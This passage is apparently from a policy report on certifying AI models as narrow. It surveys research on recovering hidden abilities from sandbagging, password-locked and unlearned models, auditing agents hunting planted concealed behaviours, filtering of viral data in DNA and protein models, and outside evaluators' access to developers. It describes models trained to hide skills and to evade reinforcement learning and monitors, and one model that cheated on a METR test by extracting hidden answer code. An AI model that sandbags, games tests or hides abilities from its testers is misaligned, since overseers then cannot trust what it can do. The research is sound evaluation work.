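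### How many examples it takes to recover an ability

The blue team took its method of training on very few examples from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduced models that perform well only when given a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. In its programming experiment, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

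On tasks with long answers, such as programs or worked solutions to mathematics problems, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains so little information.

Recovery also spread between locked subjects. If the researchers had locked a model on both mathematics and programming, training it on one helped with the other, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little for the locked ones. The results for Oak fit this pattern, since the blue team had trained it only on subjects where it was already doing its best. Likewise, a tester who trained the drug company's model on more protein examples would probably learn nothing about whether it can program.

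The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. The locked model often stayed well below its true ability when Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on answers from a mediocre model, however many examples they used. Good examples are easier to get for programming, because a tester can collect excellent programs and check that they run. They are harder to find for AI research, which a certificate might well have to cover too.

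*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering abilities from password-locked models, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse requests, and fine-tuning it on correct answers. Methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Training against refusals had some success in that study and in others, but it didn't work for Taylor and colleagues, whose models soon stopped refusing but mostly scored lower on the tests. The earlier studies had often used training questions much closer to the test questions, which may explain the difference.

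### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

A drug company that wanted to suppress a skill could use unlearning instead of a password. Unlearning methods, many of them published, are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, and the company might even believe that the one it used had worked. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 models made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each had been through one of eight unlearning methods, which were meant to remove knowledge of biology that someone could misuse.

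The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The unlearning method with the best overall rating lowered the score to 26%, about what a model would get by guessing. The best of five kinds of prompt attack, including some that use gradients to find the most effective wording, raised it to 28%. A tester who tried only these attacks would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best of six attacks that change the model's weights or activations raised the score to 66%.

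On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack, which it kept secret from most of the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning was brief, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

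These results give a regulator reason to ask for fine-tuning even if it cares only about what users can do with prompts. Fine-tuning usually reveals at least as much ability as the best prompt would, so a low score after fine-tuning makes it less likely that users will later find a prompt that does better. The five exceptions to the Institute's attack show that this score is not a strict upper limit on what prompts can reveal.

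One unlearning method did resist fine-tuning, with only one of nine attempts raising the model's score by more than 10 points. But the method had also damaged the model in other ways, leaving it barely able to hold a conversation. Che and colleagues therefore consider its resistance unremarkable, which is reasonable if the aim is a useful chatbot. A company selling a protein model might not care about conversation, and so might accept the damage. If restoring the skill takes almost as much effort as teaching it afresh, the model may deserve to be certified as narrow, but sixteen training steps are too few to establish that.

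### Testers without good examples

A tester who has no correct answers to train on, but can recognise one, usually uses reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. This would suit a regulator testing a skill in which the model might be better than any available expert.

Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden ability this way in some tasks, but only if the locked model occasionally produced a good answer. The method did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were hardly any good answers to strengthen.

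Jang and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately exploit this weakness. They trained models to consistently avoid good answers in chosen subjects. One model passed about 65% of programming tests normally and about 20% when a certain cue appeared in the task. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure in the most strongly trained version. When they fine-tuned the same model on correct programs from a smaller model, it recovered fully after about 100 training steps. On biology questions, 10 steps were enough. A regulator who relies on reinforcement learning alone could therefore pass a model whose owner had trained it to hide an ability, even though fine-tuning on an ordinary set of correct answers would have exposed it.

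These models were also easier to spot from their outputs than Cedar was. An AI monitor that saw only their final answers could reliably tell them apart from smaller, genuinely weak models. Cedar had learned to copy a genuinely weak model's answers, so a monitor had much less to notice. How well a monitor works seems to depend on how the developer suppressed the ability, which a tester can't know in advance.

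A tester with the weights can also add small random changes to them, which requires no examples. This sometimes disrupts the suppression before it damages the ability underneath, so the score rises for a while and then collapses. Jang and colleagues saw this in their programming model. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak after their game, accuracy at the best noise level rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't, a difference too small to rely on for a single model.

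*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a method that alters the activations directly. It recovered hidden abilities about as well as fine-tuning and took no more computing than running the model. However, the tester has to copy part of the activations from an honest version of the model, which a company that had suppressed a skill would be unlikely to supply.

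### Automated auditors and white-box tools

Experiments with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat an experiment once it knows the answers. Several groups have therefore replaced human testers with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

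Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest collection of this kind, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

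The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat interface. The most useful addition raised this to 58.0% by making the model continue raw text outside the usual conversation format, using a variety of openings written by a second AI model. Tools that read or alter activations did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models where they helped most, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

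Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had found the same ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to know and use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In all their experiments, the best techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model finish it. White-box techniques also helped, but less.

The sandbagging game had the opposite result, with queries failing and work on the weights succeeding, but it differed from these two studies in two ways. First, the white-box tools in these studies only read or adjusted activations, whereas Cedar was exposed by retraining. Second, a model that favours one country does so in some of its answers, so a tester who asks enough varied questions will eventually see it, but Cedar's answers didn't reveal its hidden ability unless it received the password. Taylor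 and colleagues learned nothing useful when they made their sandbagging models write the user's side of the conversation, a technique that had worked well for Cywiński and colleagues.

The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments also had a harder job than a certifier in one respect, because it had to think of the right behaviour before it could confirm it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming problems, a good clue to the planted behaviour, but the agent did not connect them to that behaviour. Someone certifying a protein model already has programming on the list of abilities to check for, so a feature that responds to program code would be useful to them immediately.

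"Black-box" access in these studies also includes writing the start of the model's reply and removing the conversation format, which a commercial interface may not allow. The protein model's tester would certainly want to do both, for instance by giving the model the first half of a program to continue. If an agreement promised query access without mentioning these options, the tester could be unable to use the best query methods known.

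Models that don't try to hide what they are doing are much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person working with an automated agent could find the saboteurs among five models. The pair identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior, so the result is only weak evidence about an applicant that has been.

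Few of these experiments gave testers the training data. In one that did, Lamerton and Roger found that a fixed set of queries revealed nothing about a model's planted loyalty to a politician when testers didn't know which politician to ask about, and little when they did. By contrast, an AI monitor that read samples of the training data gave its highest rating for concern to seven examples in one mixture, five of which were planted. The drug company's tester would have an easier search, since source code is simpler to recognise than a subtle loyalty.

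### Planted models and real applicants

These results come from a small number of models. Single-example training worked on both sandbaggers in the main game, but a method that worked on only 22% of such models would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. Taylor and colleagues say that with ten models and one blue team they can offer no statistical guarantees. Nearly all of Che and colleagues' 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs on one original model, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be. Both sandbaggers in the game also came from a single Llama model.

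The main worry in certification is that a company will deliberately suppress a skill, and the red team did much the same thing to the planted models. The common objection that nobody knows whether natural concealment works the same way therefore has less force for a certificate. A model that hid an ability through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because it might write the reasoning down, or harder, because it might adapt to the test.

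A real company, however, would have more freedom than the red team, because the rules of the sandbagging game forbade training the models to defeat white-box detectors. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they did not consider developers who deliberately make their models resist fine-tuning. They also tried locking very small models from the start of training rather than afterwards, and those models took two to four times as many examples to unlock. The number was still small, but the experiment used a toy task and does not show how that number would grow for a model with 100 billion weights. A regulator should treat the published numbers of examples as the minimum it might need.

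The testers in all these studies were looking for something hidden, whereas a certifier has to decide whether a model is narrow. The benign models in the sandbagging game were capable general models, except for Yew, which was an ordinary small chatbot. No team had to distinguish a large network trained only on proteins from a general one with its programming ability suppressed. The experiments above give figures only for the suppressed model. A fair limit also depends on how fast a narrow model learns, which has to be measured on models whose developers left the subject out of the training data.

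## Experiments on specialised medical and biological models

Those experiments used chatbots, whose makers would have no claim to an exemption. Makers of medical predictors and of DNA or protein models have a better claim, and researchers have begun to test both kinds of model. The developers of several biological models had actually left a subject out of the training data, so fine-tuning these models gives an idea of how fast a model learns a subject that is new to it.

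### An audit of 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an AI auditor could find faults in medical models through queries alone. They trained eight models of four types on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Some of the models predict death within six months, and the others predict death or dependency at six months. Each model takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient is unconscious, and returns one number.

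They then made three copies of each model and planted one fault in each copy, which gave 24 faulty models and 8 clean ones. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay after the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It was told which three kinds of problem to look for, but not that anyone had planted faults. It could write short programs that sent invented patients to the model and analysed the predictions. It audited each faulty model three times and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, typically in about 15 minutes. All three misses were on the same model, where the reversed risk factor had little effect to begin with. Because the three audits of a model always agreed, the experiment amounts to 24 trials, and the 95% confidence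 interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. A script written to look for these three kinds of fault found all 24.

Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of the two clean neural networks. To measure how well it understood a model, they had it write a formula that imitated the model's predictions, then calculated the formula's R², which is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a formula no better than always predicting the average. The average R² on these two networks was almost the same with queries alone (0.947) as with the weights (0.951).

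A companion study by Liu and Yang (2026), *Computation, not weight access*, had a similar result using simulated patients and networks with up to 38,401 weights. When Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship planted in a network in all 39 attempts, whether it was given the network's weights or its predictions. When it had the weights in its prompt but could not run calculations, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

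The stroke audit also produced many false or trivial alarms. Astra reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but tiny, usually a small step in a type of model that always predicts in steps. But 164 reports, 15% of those checked, described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models.

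A regulator who believed such a list would reject nearly every honest applicant. The order of the list helps when a model has a serious fault, since Astra put the planted fault first in 68 of its 69 successes. It helps much less with a clean model, where the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those 21 audits. The regulator would have to check every report with further queries, which a program can do with little effort.

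### Why queries were enough

Twenty-one of the 25 inputs are yes-or-no facts, and one is a count from 0 to 8. The other three are age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke. If each of those is divided into 20 levels, there are about 150 billion possible combinations, and a computer that makes a million predictions a second could run them all in less than two days.

Astra needed far fewer queries because the faults were broad. Each group with underestimated risk held 6% to 13% of the patients and was defined by two or three inputs. There are only 2,300 ways to choose three inputs out of 25, so an auditor who changes a few inputs at a time will soon find such a fault. A fault confined to one exact combination of all 25 inputs would probably go undetected in that search, but not in the two-day run. In the companion study, Liu and Yang suggest that Astra's job may have been easier because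 such models are smooth and have few inputs.

Large sequence models have neither advantage. Evo 2, a model of DNA, accepts up to a million letters at once, and there are about 1.7 × 10^17 ways to choose three positions out of a million. The effect of one letter also depends on the letters around it, so testers can't assume a change that has one effect in one sequence will have the same effect in another. The model can also return a long sequence, not just one number.

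The stroke models would not need an exemption anyway. The largest neural network that Liu and Yang considered has about 2,000 weights, and a thousand passes through the patient records would take roughly 10^11 operations, a ten-trillionth of the draft treaty's limit. Querying is least thorough for the models that do reach the limit.

### DNA and protein models with a subject left out

The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter in a genome. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, or letters of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion weights and took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). That is over twice the draft treaty's limit, so Evo 2 would have needed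 an exemption.

The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, so that the public model would not help anyone design a dangerous virus. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed viral sequences from their data. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a filter on the interface instead. *Protein Set Transformer* mentions that its web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins.

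In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on the viruses missing from its training data. In one test, the model ranked mutations in viral proteins by their effect, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

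Evo 2's outputs scored 0.034 on average, so the model appeared to lack the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning on viral genomes raised the score to 0.164 and took 28.9 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, or about $115 at $4 an hour. A probe that read the model's activations scored nearly as high, at 0.159, without retraining. That was comparable to the score of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

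So the outputs understated what the model contained, even though nobody had trained it to hide anything. The probe's score should be discounted somewhat, though, because the researchers had to train the probe on 5,600 mutations with known effects, and it could learn from those examples too. They ran the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot they describe as having no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher than the chatbot, which means the chatbot scored about 0.10. Perhaps two thirds of Evo 2's score, then, did not depend on what it had learned about DNA. All these correlations are low, and Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities remain limited even after fine-tuning.

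Black and colleagues fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on a much smaller set of 110 viral genomes, and it regained less ability. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next letter. Fine-tuning lowered Evo 2's perplexity on 12 unseen viruses from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. On a harder prediction task about an unseen virus, the model scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5 and a purpose-built tool gets 0.8. Black and colleagues call for tests that can rule an ability out, which would have to be sensitive enough to rarely miss one, and certifying a model as narrow requires the same kind of test.

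Neither study could measure how much of the missing ability fine-tuning restored, because nobody has trained an Evo 2 with the viruses left in.

### The cost of recovery by model size

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved that problem by training the comparison models themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, which learns by guessing hidden amino acids, and trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others on data without viral proteins. For the strictest version, they also removed closely related proteins from other organisms.

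Filtering made models of every size worse at guessing hidden amino acids in viral proteins, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Only the two largest filtered models were clearly worse at ranking mutations in viral proteins. At 3 billion weights, the filtered model's correlation with laboratory results was 0.124 lower than the unfiltered model's. The gap grew with size because larger unfiltered models learned much more about viruses. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other mutations.

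The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table gives the cost of restoring the ability to guess hidden amino acids, which was the more expensive ability to restore in the larger models. The dollar figures use the researchers' price of $4 an hour for an H100. The last column estimates training FLOP with the usual rule of thumb.

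| Weights in the model | FLOP to match the unfiltered model | Approximate cost | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 4 × 10^16 | Under 15 cents | Under 0.3% |
| 150 million | 2.9–4.4 × 10^17 | $1–1.50 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10^18 | $14–15 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 3 billion | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 | $47–79 | 0.2–0.4% |

Restoring the mutation rankings in models with 3 billion weights cost roughly $16 to $23. Recovery also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

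Setting a retraining budget requires measurements like these. A tester allowed to use 0.5% of the original compute would have restored the missing subject in models of every size, but 0.01% would have restored little of it in the larger models. For the drug company's model, 0.4% of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $40,000 at the same price.

That last figure is only a rough guide for programming. The company's model might have 100 billion weights, over thirty times as many as the largest that Maiwald and colleagues trained. Viral proteins also consist of the same 20 amino acids as other proteins and obey the same chemistry, so a model trained without them has already learned most of what it needs. Source code has much less in common with proteins, so a model trained without any should take longer to learn it. However, the researchers tried only ordinary fine-tuning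 on the missing sequences and note that methods that need less compute may exist. They also trained each model once, on a single design, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have widened the gap that fine-tuning had to close.

A tester could make these measurements by fine-tuning the model through an interface, if the developer allowed enough examples. For a model with 3 billion weights, full recovery took up to about 1.3 billion tokens, far more than the few hundred examples that are enough to expose many suppressed skills.

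The tester would not have an unfiltered model for comparison, though. Training a second copy of the drug company's model would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation. For a general model with programming left in, the regulator would also need to supply the code. A fixed limit on the score after retraining avoids that expense. Pairs of small models, one filtered and one unfiltered, could help the regulator choose the limit, as long as it allowed for how costs rise with model size.

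### Filtered and suppressed language models side by side

Maiwald and colleagues had no suppressed models to compare with their filtered ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds in *Deep Ignorance*. All were general language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered models, they removed documents on biology that could be misused, up to 8% to 9% of all documents in the strictest version. For the suppressed models, they left the documents in and afterwards used circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. They tested the models on relatively harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

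When tested with queries, neither kind of model consistently showed less knowledge. The suppressed models did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models did slightly worse when they had to judge each answer separately. When the prompt included 16 worked questions, the filtered models scored higher than the suppressed ones. A tester who relied on that result would have mistaken the suppressed model for the one that had never learned the subject.

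The filtered models still showed little knowledge of the subject after fine-tuning for as many as 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the suppressed models could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid the suppression but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

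The Wikipedia result suggests how a certifier could tell a recovered skill from a newly taught one. If the tester fine-tunes the protein model on text that contains no programs and its programming score jumps, the training can't have taught it the skill, so the skill was probably suppressed. If the score doesn't jump, that is weaker evidence that the skill is missing, because in the sandbagging game the model called Oak barely improved on its suppressed subject when testers trained it on other subjects.

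The filtered language models seemed much more durable than the filtered protein models, which recovered fully, but O'Brien and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a full recovery. By the same rule of thumb, 305 million tokens amounted to only about 0.06% of the computing in the language models' original training, while the protein models with 150 million weights or more needed 0.1% to 0.4%. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing.

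O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Their fine-tuning text came from a project that reportedly spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Programming data is easy to get, because anyone can download billions of lines of source code for free. To train an exempted protein model to program, its owner would therefore need only the weights and the computing power.

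### What the data records add

The biological studies also suggest how detailed the training records would have to be to show why a subject is missing.

A statement that the developer "removed viral data" could describe very different datasets. Using models with 650 million weights, Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of all entries, with one that removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of entries. The broader filter removed 42 times as many entries, but its effect on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. When they removed only some virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families. A tester would therefore need a list of what the developer removed, and preferably the filter itself.

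Even a complete list does not establish that a model lacks an ability. At 3 billion weights, retroviruses accounted for over three quarters of the loss in guessing viral amino acids, and they were the only family whose mutation rankings the researchers could be confident had worsened. The rankings for some other families hardly changed, although the developers had removed those proteins from the training data too. Even with accurate records showing that the model was trained on no viral proteins, a tester would still have to test it to find out what it could do with them.

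Training data on subjects closely related to a missing one also matters. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on others. When the two groups belonged to the same genus, less than an hour of computing on one chip was enough for the model to predict the unseen species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its own training data. When they belonged to different genera, the benefit was much smaller. In one case, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps, and in the other it did not fall significantly even after 2,000. Similarly, if the drug company removed all Python but kept the statistical language R, its model might learn Python quickly, and searching the dataset only for Python would not reveal why.

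Fine-tuning on permitted data can also restore part of what a filter removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model to predict laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it also got better at ranking viral mutations, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved an unfiltered model, so a gap remained. A certified model's test score can therefore change when the company makes an ordinary improvement inside its declared domain.

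Developers rarely publish records at this level of detail. O'Brien and colleagues found that several makers of leading models mentioned filtering their data, but none said precisely what they had filtered, how much, or how they had tested the result. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets can leave outsiders unsure what a model can do.

### One missing subject and general breadth

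A certificate would cover every ability that matters to the halt, but each of these studies looked at only one subject that a model lacked. Evo 2 and the ESM-2 models lacked part of their own domain, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* were general models missing one subject, which makes them almost the opposite of narrow models. None of the studies tried to teach a DNA or protein model to write programs, so they don't show how much effort it would take to give a protein-only model that skill, which is the measurement most relevant to the drug company.

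A model can also answer questions on a subject that its training data never covered if someone supplies the information in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about the missing biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

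Breslow and colleagues found that Evo 2 can pick up abstract rules in this way, although it was trained only on DNA. They wrote 100 rules for changing a string of eight zeros and ones, such as reversing the order or swapping every zero for a one, and represented the digits with two DNA letters. The prompt gave examples of strings before and after the change, then a new string to complete. With 128 examples, the versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights were right more than 40% of the time. Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba language model trained with a similar amount of computing, was right about 35% of the time.

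The comparison may favour Evo 2, as Breslow and colleagues say, because long strings of a few repeated letters are familiar to a DNA model and odd to a language model. Inferring rules for eight digits is also far short of writing software. But an inspector could not have learned from a list of Evo 2's training data that it could infer such rules, and the accuracy of both models kept rising with the number of examples.

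A tester could use queries alone to check whether the protein model can learn to program from its prompt. The tester would put a programming manual and a few hundred worked examples in the prompt, then ask for a new program. The result would depend on how much text the model accepts at once, so the certificate would have to state that limit, and the company would need a new test if it later raised the limit.

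## Access that outside testers and regulators have obtained

The researchers in these experiments could retrain their models as often as they liked, and many had chosen the training data themselves. An outsider who tests a commercial model gets only the access that the developer agrees to give or can be legally required to give.

### Tests shortly before release

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give testers more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the testers publish.

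Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. OpenAI says it has supported tests of earlier versions since GPT-4. Under a halt on training, testing only the final version would be too late, because the company would already have done the training that the certificate would permit.

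Testers have also had little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who call for at least 20 business days even at the lowest of their three access levels. The blue team in the sandbagging game ran out of time after 240 person-hours, about a week and a half of full-time work for four people.

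In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fairly generous access of this kind. METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol both in its final form and in a version without guardrails, and could read the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust and relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

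A certifier would have to decide before testing how to score cheating. A protein model that breaks into the test software to find the answers to a programming exercise has shown that it can program, even though it failed the exercise.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

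Testers can sometimes work without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and the developer took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their weights. Anyone can retrain such a model or read its activations, but a certifier would still need to get the training data from the company because the published files don't include it.

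### Government institutes

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. A certificate for a narrow model would probably cover several of the same skills.

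OpenAI described similar work in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. It said it had worked with both institutes and with private testers. It also said it had given third-party assessors early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release.

The institutes have had deeper access to safeguards than to models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that both institutes had received prototypes of its filters, documents on how they worked, and the scores the filters gave to individual messages. They could also compare versions of the system with different amounts of protection, including none. Such access would let testers detect a general model behind a filter, but not a skill suppressed by fine-tuning.

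These arrangements were voluntary, and neither institute could compel a company to take part.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic had explained that embedded evaluators, unlike other outsiders, could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff who made them.

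Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from evaluators, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters for assessing risk. When it does matter, staff may share it with explicit approval.

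Access to a model's architecture would nearly always matter for a narrowness certificate. The tester has to inspect the output layer and compare the declared FLOP with the number of weights, and a developer might well treat the layer and the weight count as part of the architecture.

春夏冬 also describes three tiers of access that Anthropic has set out. In the first, Anthropic decides what evaluators need for a narrow question and must approve what they publish. In the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can have certain kinds of information removed. The third gives evaluators employee-like access and much the same publication rights as the second, and so far includes only METR's team.

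Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact. METR can state publicly how much access and information it had.

Other evaluators have worked mainly from documents. SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological threats, reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. This approach is also practical for checking training records, since they too are mostly files that reviewers will need to ask about.

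Non-public material can change a tester's conclusion. According to 春夏冬, when METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it saw past examples of worrying model behaviour and how the company's monitoring had responded. The examples persuaded METR that two of the risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. METR did this review under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

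Anthropic used its redaction rights much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

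A certificate could face the same problem. The strongest evidence that the protein model is narrow might be a list of its datasets and a learning curve from retraining, and the company would have commercial reasons to keep both secret. A domestic regulator could read the full report in confidence, but the company's competitors, who must obey the halt, would have to trust the tester's conclusion.

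### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026, with agreements covering four organisations. Each organisation gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its particular assessment. This can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

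| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, staff |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own tools |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
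| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |

Together, these lists cover most of what a certifier would want, including weights in some form, training data and source code. But no single assessor gets all of it, and each agreement limits the questions they can ask. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

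Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff spend six weeks on site, starting in early December. OpenAI had to approve each staff member and can check for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

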